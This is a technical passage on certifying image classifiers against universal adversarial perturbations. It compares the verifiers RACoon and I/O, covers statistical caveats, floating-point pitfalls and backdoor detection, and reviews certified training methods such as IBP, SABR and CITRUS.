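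The larger batches in Banerjee and Singh's tests probably contained harder images, which would explain why certified accuracy fell as k grew instead of rising. On the ordinarily trained digit network, RACoon's certified accuracy was 54.0% at k = 20, 53.0% at k = 30 and 51.0% at k = 50. The individual verifier's accuracy also fell, from 38.5% at k = 20 to 35.8% at k = 50, even though its expected value doesn't depend on k. Subtracting the individual verifier's result largely removes the effect of harder images. The table gives each relational verifier's gain over the individual verifier, in percentage points, on five digit networks. "I/O" is the method of Zeng and colleagues.

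| training | I/O, k = 20 | I/O, k = 50 | RACoon, k = 20 | RACoon, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 9.5 | 14.2 | 15.5 | 15.2 |
| adversarial | 1.5 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 9.2 |
| for certification (IBP) | 0.5 | 2.6 | 14.5 | 14.6 |
| for certification (DiffAI) | 5.0 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 13.4 |
| for certification (COLT) | 0.0 | 1.0 | 16.5 | 16.8 |

The I/O method's gain grew with k on every network, while RACoon's hardly changed on most. A likely reason is that RACoon chooses slopes jointly for only six inputs, regardless of the batch size. At k = 50, most of the uncertified inputs may have only the bounds that the verifier computed for each one separately.

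The certificate can also fall as k grows if the solver runs out of time. The proof that the expected value never falls with k applies to exact minima, and to the minimum of the I/O program as long as the linear bounds for each input stay the same. But if the solver stops early, the certificate is below that minimum, and the gap tends to widen with more inputs. Suppose the solver finishes on 20 inputs and certifies 60%. On 100 inputs the program's minimum might be 65%, but the solver might have certified only 57% when it stops.

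Solving times can rise steeply with the number of inputs. When Banerjee and Singh went from 20 to 50 inputs on the ordinarily trained digit network, the I/O method's average time rose from 2.65 to 31.76 seconds. On the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, it rose from 3.46 seconds for 10 inputs to 91.74 seconds for 25. Part of the increase is avoidable, because their implementation of the I/O method did not first remove inputs that the individual verifier had certified. RACoon removes them, and it took 4.16 seconds for the 50 digits and 19.39 seconds for the 25 photographs.

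A reasonable approach is to collect as many inputs as possible, make the batches as large as the solver can finish, and average the results. Very large batches may add little. In the running example, increasing the batch size from 1 input to 20 raises the expected accuracy by 0.26, and increasing it from 20 to 100 adds only 0.04. The batch size k has to be fixed before the final run, for instance through a trial on separate inputs, because picking the best-looking k afterwards would bias the result.

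### When the bound applies

The inputs must be drawn independently. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so with a thousand consecutive frames from ten videos, the true uncertainty may be closer to that of a sample of ten.

The network must also be fixed before the sample is drawn. If the sample includes training images, the network, and therefore δ*, depends on the sample, and the second step of the proof fails. The same problem arises when a developer compares several networks on one sample and reports the bound only for the best.

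Nobody may select inputs or batches after seeing the results. If a tester verifies ten independent batches of 20 and reports only the highest certificate with the usual deduction for k = 20, the chance of error could be as high as 65% instead of 10%. To keep it at 10%, the tester can set ξ = 0.01 for each batch, which raises the deduction from 0.28 to 0.41. Averaging all ten batches instead lowers the deduction to 0.08.

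The tester may select inputs by a rule fixed in advance, but the bound then applies only to the population of inputs that meet the rule. Suresh and colleagues, for example, report percentages of correctly classified images only. For their standard CIFAR-10 network, the deduction for 500 images is 5 percentage points, which lowers the certified figure from 65.4% to about 60%. As a share of all images, the figure falls from about 41% to 38%.

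Finally, the inputs the network receives in use have to come from the same distribution as the sample. If they don't, a larger sample doesn't help. If a tenth of the inputs come from a new source, such as a different scanner, the network could be wrong on all of them, and the 84.73% for Conv-4-layer would guarantee an accuracy of only 0.9 · 84.73% = 76.3%.

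## Checking a reported bound and putting it to use

Before relying on a certified k-UAP accuracy, a reader should ask, in this order:

1. Did the testers leave out inputs that the network misclassifies without a perturbation?
2. What is the budget ε, in which norm, and on what scale are the inputs?
3. How many inputs share δ, and how did the testers choose them?
4. How long did the verifier run, and with which settings?
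5. Did the solver finish? If not, is the figure its proved bound or only the best solution it had found?
6. Could rounding errors make the proof false for the network in use?

### What the percentage measures

Suresh and colleagues left out misclassified inputs. This matters little for handwritten digits, where most networks are at least 97% accurate, but a great deal for photographs. Their 59.8% for the small DiffAI network on CIFAR-10 corresponds to only about 27% of all images, because that network classifies 45.9% of unperturbed test images correctly.

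When a paper doesn't make clear which images it counted, the individual certificates can give a clue. Banerjee and Singh describe their inputs as randomly selected. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 1/255, their individual verifier certified 52.0% of 100 images. On a network with the same name, Suresh and colleagues certified 44.8% of the correctly classified images, or about 28% of all images. If the true rate were 28%, a random sample of 100 images would very rarely give 52%. So Banerjee and Singh probably left out misclassified images too, or the two networks have different weights.

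The pixel change that a budget allows depends on how the network scales its inputs and on the norm. Many digit networks first subtract the average pixel value and divide by the standard deviation, which is about 0.31. A budget of 0.1 applied after this step is only 0.031 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by ε gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 28ε, so a certificate for Euclidean lengths up to 0.3 covers an L-infinity budget of only 2.7/255.

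Settings alone can change the result substantially. On one digit network trained for certification, Banerjee and Singh had RACoon choose slopes jointly for every pair among seven inputs instead of for a single pair. Certified accuracy rose from 55.5% to 69.5%, and average running time from 0.9 to 1.9 seconds.

### Why figures for k = 10, 20 and 50 are not comparable

Both papers tested networks with the same names at the same budgets. The table gives the certified percentages, where "I/O" is the method of Zeng and colleagues.

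| network | verifier | Banerjee and Singh | Suresh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, ε = 1/255 | individual | 52.0 (k = 10) | 44.8 (k = 50) |
| | I/O | 55.0 | 45.4 |
| | RACoon | 58.0 | 45.4 |
| digits, DiffAI, ε = 0.13 | individual | 56.0 (k = 20) | 51.8 (k = 50) |
| | I/O | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| | RACoon | 68.0 | 58.4 |

The expected k-UAP accuracy cannot fall as k grows, yet every figure is lower at k = 50. Part of the difference probably comes from the images, because the individual verifier's result is also lower in the second paper, and its expected value doesn't depend on k. The 52.0% figure comes from only 100 images, so its standard error is about 5 points.

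Subtracting the individual verifier's result doesn't solve the problem. On the digits, RACoon's gain over that verifier is 12.0 points at k = 20 and 6.6 at k = 50. The larger k doesn't seem to be the cause, since the gain was 13.4 points in Banerjee and Singh's own test with 50 digits. The papers probably differ in something else, such as the weights, the sampled digits or the verifier's settings.

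Small differences between reported results mean little, even within one paper. For the large DiffAI digit network, Banerjee and Singh report RACoon's result as 91.5% in one table and 93.0% in another. A fair comparison requires running both verifiers on the same network and inputs with the same time limit.

### Proved bounds and best solutions

If a solver stops early, only its proved lower bound is a certificate. In the running example, suppose the solver has tried only δ = 0 when time runs out. The network classifies all three inputs correctly there, so the lowest accuracy the solver has found is 100%. The true minimum is 2/3, and the proved bound may still be 1/3.

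Banerjee and Singh's soundness theorem applies to the exact minimum of their optimization program. Their average running times of a few seconds suggest that the solver usually finished. Suresh and colleagues stop each program after ten minutes and keep the highest accuracy from any of them. This is valid if every program contributes its proved bound. But if unfinished programs contributed their best solutions instead, keeping the highest would select the one that overstates accuracy the most. The solver's log normally includes both the proved bound and the best solution's value, so it is worth asking for.

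Rounding the proved bound up to the next multiple of 1/k can give the wrong multiple if the solver's output is slightly too high. With k = 20, a solver may print a bound of 0.55 as 0.5500001, which would round up to 0.60. Subtracting a small tolerance before rounding avoids this error.

### Rounding errors

Computers round almost every number when they run the verifier and the network. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this rounding to find inputs to a pretrained network that contradict a complete verifier's robustness claims.

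A rounding error can make the solver discard a case that contains a harmful δ. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, tested several verifiers on a network that an earlier team had built to trigger numerical errors in optimisation. MIPVerify and two other optimisation-based verifiers issued false certificates, but β-CROWN, which relies on passing bounds through the network, did not. The k-UAP verifiers of Zeng, Banerjee, Suresh and their colleagues all end by solving a mixed-integer program with Gurobi, so they share some of this risk, although those programs do not encode the network's hidden layers.

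Without a solver, anyone can easily recheck a proof that a subset has no common perturbation by using exact fractions to recompute the minimum of the weighted average of the linear bounds. This confirms the last step of the proof but not the linear bounds.

The other danger is that the deployed network computes something different from the network in the proof. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. Subtracting 2²⁴ before adding 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues built such sums into a digit-classification network as hidden switches. On one graphics processor, one such network was 98.11% accurate when it processed images in batches of ten and 0.11% accurate when it processed them one at a time.

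All ten verifier set-ups in the test detected that switch, but they all missed another that depends on whether the network runs in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. They also missed a harder version of the order-based switch, though none of the eight test environments triggered it.

Rounding is a much smaller problem when nobody has tampered with the weights. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched for false certificates from a verifier that itself computes exactly. On three naturally trained networks, the search found none for test images at the usual budgets. It found counterexamples only at tiny budgets, between about 4·10⁻⁸ and 2·10⁻⁶. Murray then added a bias of a million or more to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled it in the next layer. The networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but the search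 now refuted 24 of 9,549 certificates for digits and 7.9% of those for CIFAR-10.

Murray bounds how far rounding can move the network's scores at any input within the budget, and requires the margin to exceed that amount as well. Subtracting the largest possible rounding error in each margin from its constant bᵢⱼ before running the program should extend this method to the k-UAP problem. This correction matters for a network from an untrusted supplier.

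### A wide gap between attack and certificate

Zeng and colleagues compared defences by training a residual network, ResNet-4B, in six ways. They attacked each version with three universal attacks and computed its certified accuracy on 100 images, averaged over three runs. The table gives percentages, and the accuracy under attack is the lowest of the three results.

| training | certified, 16/255 | under attack, 16/255 | certified, 80/255 | under attack, 80/255 |
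|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.33 | 98.62 | 0 | 26.46 |
| adversarial, one step | 27.33 | 98.87 | 0 | 79.22 |
| adversarial, several steps | 30.67 | 98.82 | 0 | 95.13 |
| universal adversarial, one step | 24.00 | 98.82 | 0 | 96.68 |
| universal adversarial, several steps | 28.99 | 98.89 | 0 | 97.50 |
| for certification (IBP) | 95.66 | 98.59 | 40.67 | 94.83 |

At 16/255, the attacks lower the ordinary network's accuracy only from 99.03% to 98.62%, but the certificate guarantees 0.33%. Weak attacks could explain this gap. The attacks work on this network at 80/255, so they aren't broken, but a better attack might succeed at 16/255.

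Loose bounds are the more likely explanation. At 16/255, the ordinary and IBP networks have almost the same accuracy under attack, yet their certified accuracies differ by 95 points. IBP training directly tightens the bounds, so much of that difference probably reflects how easy each network is to verify.

The set-up is also odd. Zeng and colleagues label the data CIFAR-10, but all six networks they report at this budget are about 99% accurate on unperturbed images, while the CIFAR-10 networks of Suresh and colleagues range from 45.9% to 63.9%. An adversarially trained ResNet-4B has a certified accuracy of 30.67% here at 16/255, but 0% at the smaller budget of 3/255 in Zeng and colleagues' main results. They also describe ordinary CIFAR-10 networks as severely susceptible even at 1/255.

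Until someone repeats the experiment, these percentages are poor evidence about CIFAR-10. They would make sense if the images were handwritten digits, but the appendix describes ResNet-4B as taking three colour channels, which suggests they were not. The appendix also gives a training time of 500 epochs (passes through the data), which might explain 99% accuracy if the testers used training images. That explanation is hard to believe for the IBP network, because training for certification usually lowers accuracy a lot on CIFAR-10.

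Several tests would help separate loose bounds from weak attacks:

- Run the network on the δ that the solver returns. If most predictions are wrong, the attacks missed a damaging perturbation. Otherwise the bounds are loose at that δ.
- Fit the attack to the same 100 images, with many random starts. The published attack accuracies have too many decimal places to come from 100 images, so they describe a larger set.
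- Run a complete individual verifier on some of the images. Every image it proves safe but the linear bounds did not is a case of loose bounds.

The table is also weak evidence for ranking the defences. Zeng and colleagues find it surprising that universal adversarial training gives lower certified accuracy than standard adversarial training at 16/255. But the differences are 3.3 and 1.7 points, and the results for standard adversarial training vary by about 6 points between runs. They also write that universal training gives higher certified accuracy at 80/255, but their table lists zero for all four adversarially trained networks. Universal training does improve accuracy under attack at that size.

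### Faulty scanners and planted triggers

A bound on shared errors is useful even without an attacker. Banerjee and Singh considered strings of 20 handwritten zeros and ones in which a faulty device distorts every digit the same way, and bounded how many digits a network could misread. For one network trained for certification, with ε = 0.30, the average bound was 12 digits with an individual verifier and 3 with RACoon. If the bound for a string is 3, an error-correcting code that repairs three errors will recover the string.

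Certificates can also help in the search for backdoors. An attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some training images and labels them all with one target class. The trained network behaves normally until the trigger appears. An added trigger is a shared δ, so a certificate at a budget at least as large as the trigger limits how far it can lower accuracy. With ten equally common classes, a trigger that always works leaves about 10% of predictions correct, because only images already in the target class are classified correctly. Zeng and colleagues certified 86.3% accuracy at 6/255 for an ordinarily trained digit network, which rules out any such trigger of that size on the tested images.

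They then planted a faint trigger, with a largest pixel change of 5/255, in 20% of the training images. The network's certified accuracy collapsed before ε reached 5/255, but the same architecture trained on clean data showed no such collapse. A collapse suggests a planted trigger but doesn't prove there is one, because loose bounds can also cause a collapse and a defender often has no clean network for comparison.

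The certificate could not reveal a small patch at full strength (a pixel change of 255/255), because no useful certificate exists at that budget, and the poisoned and clean networks had similar certified accuracies at smaller budgets.

For such triggers, Zeng and colleagues used a different test. They adversarially trained ten networks on the suspect data, fed them 100 images of random noise and computed the certified accuracy for each class. The target class had a noticeably high value, which rose with the share of poisoned images. They attribute this to adversarial training, which they say makes a network rely on strong, easily learned patterns such as the trigger. The test worked for three kinds of trigger, but the target was class 0 each time, so other target classes would be worth testing.

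*Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Long Pham and Jun Sun, 2022) limits the trigger's shape instead of its strength. It combines bounds on the network with statistical sampling to show that no patch of a given size reaches a stated success rate. For example, a patch that works on 80% of images works on all five images in a random set with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If a verifier proves that, for nearly every sampled set of five, no single patch works on all five images, then a patch with 80% success is very unlikely to exist.

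Randomized smoothing gives another kind of guarantee. It adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the most common prediction. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that, if the winning class gets a share p > 1/2 of the votes under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, no δ shorter than

σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

changes the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and the length is Euclidean. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the length is 1.16, which for a digit covers an L-infinity budget of about 10.6/255. Since p comes from a sample of noisy copies, the guarantee holds only with high probability. It also applies to the vote, not to the original network, and Banerjee and Singh note that smoothed models are expensive to run.

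Some versions of smoothing for backdoors also add noise to the training data. Zeng and colleagues point out that smoothing methods for backdoors need access to that data and work only with particular learning algorithms.

| method | what it needs | triggers it covers | what it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-UAP certificate | the network and k labelled inputs | any added pattern within ε | a proof for those inputs |
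| class-by-class test | the training data and ten new networks | tested on three kinds, including a full-strength patch | a warning |
| Pham and Sun | the network and sampled images | patches of a fixed size, at any strength | a statistical guarantee |
| smoothing for backdoors | the training data and a special training method | changes of limited size | a probabilistic guarantee for the smoothed model |

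### How large a network can be

In 2023, Zeng and colleagues called handling ImageNet networks a challenging open problem. RACoon and RABBit have the same limit, and the largest networks in the papers that introduced them have 2.5 million parameters. Individual certificates now cover larger networks. The 2026 competition produced proofs for VGG-16, and Murray reports that Lipschitz-based certification has reached models with billions of parameters.

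A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the margin can change, so the margin at x + δ is at least the margin at x minus L times the length of δ. Checking this takes milliseconds. But the bound falls equally fast in every direction, so it can never show that two inputs need different perturbations. In the running example, L is 2 and the bound for both 3 and −3 is 0.2 − 2·|δ|. It is negative whenever |δ| exceeds 0.1, and the certified accuracy stays at 1/3.

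Smoothing also works on ImageNet networks because it only requires running them, but it too certifies each input separately. Linear bounds in δ can detect the conflict between 3 and −3, but they take a lot of memory at ImageNet's size. Each bound has 150,528 coefficients, one per pixel value, and each image needs a bound for each of its 999 wrong classes. For 100 images, that is about 15 billion coefficients, or 60 gigabytes at four bytes each. A verifier could save memory by first dropping the wrong classes that individual bounds rule out, but only where those bounds are tight enough.

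## Training a network so that the bound is higher

The tightness of a verifier's bounds depends on the network's weights as well as on the verifier, so a developer can also raise the certified accuracy by training the network differently. Training methods differ in which perturbations they train against and in whether they estimate the worst-case damage from below, with an attack, or from above, with a proof.

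### One worst δ for all inputs, or one for each

To do well against a shared perturbation, training should choose the network's weights θ to

minimise over θ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of (1/N) · Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ + δ) ],

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss and N is the number of training inputs. Ordinary robust training gives each input its own worst case:

minimise over θ [ (1/N) · Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(xᵢ + δᵢ) ].

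*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) points out that the shared loss always lies between the loss without a perturbation and the loss with tailored perturbations. In the running example, the loss is 0.40 without a perturbation, 0.48 under the worst shared δ and 0.78 under tailored perturbations.

Lowering the tailored loss therefore also limits the shared loss, but it can reduce accuracy unnecessarily. Suppose the inputs are 3 from class A and 2.2 from class B, with ε = 1. The example network switches from B to A at 2.9, so it classifies both correctly. A shared δ can make it misclassify 3 only if δ is at most −0.1, and 2.2 only if δ is at least 0.7, so at least one prediction is always correct. To protect 3 against tailored perturbations, a network would have to predict A everywhere from 2 to 4, and would then misclassify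 2.2 even without a perturbation. Both networks guarantee an accuracy of 1/2 under a shared δ, but only the first classifies both unperturbed inputs correctly.

### Training against attacks

Universal adversarial training, the method of Shafahi and colleagues, keeps a single δ throughout training and updates it along with the weights. For each batch of images, it does the following:

1. Add the current δ to every image and adjust the weights to lower the average loss.
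2. Compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to δ, and move every entry of δ by ε in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Cut any entry outside the budget back to ε or −ε.

This doubles the training time. A faster version computes both gradients in the same pass through the network and takes only slightly longer than ordinary training. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

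| training | no perturbation | under a universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| against tailored attacks | 87.25% | 86.1% |
| universal | 93.50% | 91.8% |
| universal, cheaper version | 93.5% | 86.1% |

Training against tailored attacks took about four times as much computation as universal training and gave lower accuracy in both columns. On ImageNet, with a budget of 10/255, universal training raised AlexNet's accuracy under attack from 3.9% to 42.0% and lowered its ordinary accuracy from 56.4% to 49.5%.

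Mummadi and colleagues doubted that a δ updated once per batch could keep up with the changing weights. Their shared adversarial training computes new perturbations for every batch. It splits the batch into groups of s images and takes four or five gradient steps to find one δ per group, capping each image's loss at about 1.6. It then trains on the perturbed images. With s = 1 this is ordinary adversarial training. If the attacks always found the worst δ, then

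loss with tailored δ = loss(s = 1) ≥ loss(s = 2) ≥ loss(s = 4) ≥ … ≥ loss with one shared δ,

because merging two groups forces them to agree on a perturbation. Larger groups therefore bring training closer to the shared goal, and they take no extra time.

Mummadi and colleagues measured robustness by the smallest budget at which their attack made 75% of predictions wrong. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 93.25%, this budget was 14.9 on the 0-to-255 scale. Training with groups of 64 raised it to 22.7 with no loss of accuracy, or to 44.1 with accuracy reduced to 90%. At the same accuracy, training with s = 1 gave a budget about 5 lower.

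Making a network more robust to shared perturbations can make it less robust to tailored ones. Mummadi and colleagues attacked networks that label every pixel of a street scene, searching for the smallest perturbation that made the network output the labels of a chosen false scene. The table gives the perturbation sizes they needed for two networks that were about equally accurate on unperturbed images.

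| training | tailored perturbation | universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | 11 | 62.5 |
| s = 5 | 5.9 | 111.7 |

One explanation is that a perturbation tailored to one image can erase that image's edges, while a universal perturbation can only add patterns. Training with universal perturbations therefore mostly teaches the network to ignore added patterns.

### Why resisting attacks does not produce a certificate

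An attack finds one harmful δ, so the loss it reaches is a lower bound on the worst loss. Training that reduces this lower bound does not necessarily reduce the upper bound a verifier can prove.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained against attacks at 2/255 kept 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong set of tailored attacks. Yet α,β-CROWN could not prove any of the first ten test images safe, even with 1,000 seconds for each. The proofs probably failed because the network had many unstable ReLUs. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, used interval bounds to count unstable ReLUs in CIFAR-10 networks, also at 2/255. On average, 65.5% of the ReLUs were unstable in an attack-trained network, but only 1.18% in one trained on interval bounds.

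*Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* reports a similar contrast on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A universally trained network with 94.28% standard accuracy (accuracy without a perturbation) had a certified accuracy of only 0.87% for sets of five images. Shafahi and colleagues report 91.6% accuracy under a universal attack for a network with the same standard accuracy.

Loose bounds may not explain this whole gap. The 91.6% is the accuracy when one δ is applied to the whole test set, while the certificate allows a different δ for every five images, which can lower accuracy further. When Shafahi and colleagues attacked this type of network with a separate δ for each image, its accuracy fell to 2.57%. The true accuracy for sets of five could therefore be far below 91.6%.

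### Interval bounds as a training loss

Certified training reduces an upper bound on the loss instead. The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), computes a lower bound m̲ⱼ on the margin against each wrong class j by passing intervals through the network. It then uses the loss that these worst margins would give:

ℓ_IBP = ln( 1 + Σⱼ e^(−m̲ⱼ) ).

This value is at least as high as the loss under any perturbation δ within the budget, whether δ is shared across inputs or tailored to one. Every step in computing it is differentiable, so ordinary gradient descent can reduce it.

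However, IBP also penalises the network for the looseness of the intervals. The earlier margin h(δ) = ReLU(δ + 0.5) − ReLU(δ) + 0.1 never falls below 0.1, although its interval bound is −0.9. If both ReLU terms are multiplied by an adjustable weight c, the interval bound becomes 0.1 − c, which is positive only if c is below 0.1. Training that makes the bound positive would reduce the margin at δ = 0 from 0.6 to less than 0.15 without improving the true minimum. The looseness builds up quickly in deep networks. Müller and colleagues found that most layers of weighted sums widen the intervals by a factor of 10 to 100, while the ReLUs only partly narrow them again.

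Training with tighter bounds has consistently given networks lower certified accuracy than training with IBP. To explain this, Müller and colleagues cite earlier work by Nikola Jovanović and others, who found that tighter bounds make the loss much harder to minimise.

### Small boxes around an adversarial example

SABR, the method of Müller and colleagues, keeps interval bounds but applies them to a small part of the budget:

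1. Choose a half-width η, a fixed fraction of ε.
2. Run an attack on the input, and move the resulting δ inward if necessary so that it stays at least η from the edge of the budget.
3. Pass a box of half-width η around that perturbed input through the network, and use the IBP loss for this box.

With η = 0 this is adversarial training, and with η = ε it is IBP. For h, the attack finds a δ of −0.5 or lower. With η = 0.1, the interval bound on the box around that δ is 0.1, which is exact, so training does not push c to shrink.

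SABR's loss is not a sound bound, since a worse δ may lie outside the box. Müller and colleagues therefore certified each finished network with MN-BaB, a verifier that splits ReLUs into cases. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR had a standard accuracy of 79.24% and an individually certified accuracy of 62.84%, compared with 66.84% and 52.85% for IBP. The gain in certified accuracy was much smaller at 8/255, from 34.97% to 35.13%.

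The verifier has to suit the way the network was trained. As Müller and colleagues shrank the boxes used in training, the accuracy they could certify with interval bounds dropped quickly. With MN-BaB, certified accuracy rose at first, because the networks became more accurate, and fell only when the boxes were too small to keep the networks easy to verify.

### CITRUS: training on the other inputs' perturbations

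SABR still trains the network against each input's own worst perturbation. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, presented at the computer-vision conference ECCV in 2024, introduces CITRUS, the first certified training method for perturbations shared across inputs. *Scalable Relational Verification and Training for Deep Neural Networks*, by Banerjee, Xu and Singh, presents CITRUS together with the RACoon verifier.

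Let C(j) be the set of all δ within the budget that fool the network on at least j inputs. (The paper writes k for j, but in k-UAP accuracy k is the number of inputs.) Now let each input have its own worst δ, but only from this set, and average the losses:

E(j) = (1/N) · Σᵢ max over δ in C(j) of ℓ(xᵢ + δ).

Suppose the shared δ with the highest average loss fools J inputs. The first theorem is a chain of upper bounds:

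highest average loss under one δ ≤ E(J) ≤ E(J − 1) ≤ … ≤ E(2) ≤ E(1).

The first inequality holds because that δ belongs to C(J), so its loss on each input is at most the maximum over C(J). The others hold because any δ that fools at least j inputs also fools at least j − 1, so C(j − 1) contains C(j).

E(J) is the tightest of these bounds, but finding J would require knowing the worst δ. Ordinary certified training has a goal close to E(1). CITRUS instead targets E(2), which excludes every perturbation that fools only one input.

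E(2) is a guaranteed upper bound only if J is at least 2. In the running example, J is 1, since no δ fools two of the inputs, and C(2) is empty. The paper argues that if J = 1, training has probably succeeded already. That need not be true, because J counts the errors under the δ with the highest *loss*. In the earlier example with ten images, one perturbation causes a loss of 100 on a single image and 0.1 on the rest, and the other causes a loss of 3 and an error on all ten. If these were the only two perturbations allowed, J would be 1 even though the second fools every image. E(2) would be 3, well below the highest average loss of about 10.1.

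Computing C(2) is impractical, so the second theorem replaces it with a larger set. Any δ that fools at least two inputs in a batch fools at least one besides input i. The highest loss on input i over C(2) is therefore no higher than its highest loss over all the perturbations that fool some *other* input in the batch. (The paper's proof also assumes that a harmful δ always gives a higher loss than a harmless one, but this argument doesn't need that.)

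CITRUS approximates the larger set with SABR's small boxes. For each batch of five images, it does the following:

1. Attack each image separately, with 20 gradient steps, to get perturbations δ₁ to δ₅.
2. Add to each image i the four perturbations found for the other images, but not its own.
3. Compute the IBP loss on a box of half-width η around each of these 20 perturbed images.
4. Add up the 20 losses and adjust the weights.

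In symbols, the loss for image i is

Σ over j ≠ i of ℓ_IBP( box of half-width η around xᵢ + δⱼ ).

In the running example, ε = 1 and the margin at 3 is 2·ReLU(0.5 + δ) − 0.8. For a batch containing only 3 and −3, the attacks might return −0.5 for 3 and 0.5 for −3. With η = 0.1, both boxes lie well inside the budget. SABR puts each box around the input's own perturbation, where the lowest margin is −0.8 and the loss is 1.17. CITRUS swaps the perturbations, so the box for 3 covers every δ from 0.4 to 0.6, and the lowest margin is 2·0.9 − 0.8 = 1.0. By symmetry, the lowest margin for −3 is also 1.0. The loss on each input is then only 0.31, so training does much less to change a network that no shared δ can fool on both inputs.

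As in SABR, the boxes are unsound because they cover only part of the perturbation budget. Even with η at 0.9ε, a box in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image fills less than one part in 10¹⁴⁰ of the budget's volume. The training loss therefore guarantees nothing about the finished network, and certifying it requires running a verifier after training.

### How much CITRUS gains

The paper used RACoon to certify whole test sets in batches of five images. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy under a shared perturbation δ, both in percent. TAPS, a competing method, trains the first part of the network with interval bounds and the rest with attacks.

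| images | ε | IBP | SABR | TAPS | CITRUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| digits | 0.1 | 98.84 / 98.12 | 99.23 / 98.37 | 99.19 / 98.65 | 99.27 / 98.41 |
| digits | 0.3 | 97.67 / 94.76 | 98.75 / 95.37 | 98.53 / 95.24 | 99.04 / 95.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 66.84 / 59.41 | 79.24 / 65.38 | 79.76 / 66.62 | 83.45 / 66.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 48.94 / 39.05 | 52.38 / 41.57 | 52.82 / 40.90 | 63.12 / 39.88 |
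| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 25.92 / 18.50 | 28.85 / 21.53 | 28.98 / 24.71 | 35.62 / 26.27 |

CITRUS has the highest standard accuracy in every row, by up to 10.3 points. But it leads in certified accuracy by at most 1.56 points, and its certified accuracy is below that of TAPS on digits at 0.1 and below that of both SABR and TAPS on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. So its main benefit is losing less standard accuracy for a similar guarantee.

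The gap in certified accuracy between CITRUS and attack-based training is far larger. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy was 39.88% with CITRUS and 1.51% with a version of universal adversarial training that uses a separate δ for each class. (The paper's introduction gives 35.62% instead of 39.88%, but 35.62% is the standard accuracy on TinyImageNet.) The class-wise network had a standard accuracy of 94.91%, nearly 32 points above CITRUS.

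Most of CITRUS's gain in standard accuracy comes from leaving out each image's own perturbation. Adding it back lowered standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 63.12% to 50.24% and raised certified accuracy only from 39.88% to 40.06%. Larger boxes and larger batches also tended to raise certified accuracy and lower standard accuracy. The batches are small because the number of boxes grows with the square of the batch size. Even with five images per batch, training at 8/255 took about 20 hours, compared with 4 for SABR.

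### Choosing how much accuracy to give up

The right balance depends on how often the network faces an attack. If an attacker perturbs a share q of the inputs, the guaranteed overall accuracy is roughly

(1 − q) · standard accuracy + q · certified accuracy.

On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, CITRUS's standard accuracy is 10.74 points higher than SABR's and its certified accuracy is 1.69 points lower. If standard accuracy is weighted by the share of inputs left unperturbed and certified accuracy by the share perturbed, SABR is better only if the attacker perturbs more than 86% of the inputs.

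Comparing one network per method can mislead, because each method can trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, or the reverse. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned several methods across the range of trade-offs and usually found settings that matched or beat the published results on both measures. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, better tuning raised both accuracies for SABR by more than a percentage point. At 8/255 the methods performed about equally well, and plain IBP was among the best when standard accuracy mattered most.

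CITRUS's competitors may therefore be stronger than the comparison suggests. It would be fairer to tune SABR to about 63% standard accuracy at 8/255 and then certify it against a shared δ.

Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly tune these methods on the test set. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned them on separate images, the results were worse in every case. Tuning on the test set also means that a certificate for that set can't be extended to the whole distribution.

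### Newer training methods

AD-CERT, the method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), starts with an attack-trained teacher network. It trains a student network to give the same class probabilities on attacked images as the teacher gives on clean ones, and adds the IBP loss. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the student had 68.39% accuracy under AutoAttack and 65.08% individually certified accuracy. The teacher was slightly more accurate under attack, but its certified accuracy was close to zero.

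AD-CERT targets tailored perturbations, but its individual certificates also cover a shared δ. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, this is enough for it and two other recent methods to overtake CITRUS on both measures:

| method | standard accuracy | certified accuracy | δ in the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CITRUS | 35.62% | 26.27% | shared by five images |
| MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 27.73% | separate for each image |
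| CC-DIST | 43.78% | 27.88% | separate for each image |
| AD-CERT | 40.06% | 28.19% | separate for each image |

MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the attack loss and the IBP loss. CC-DIST trains a network to match a teacher network's internal features rather than its class probabilities.

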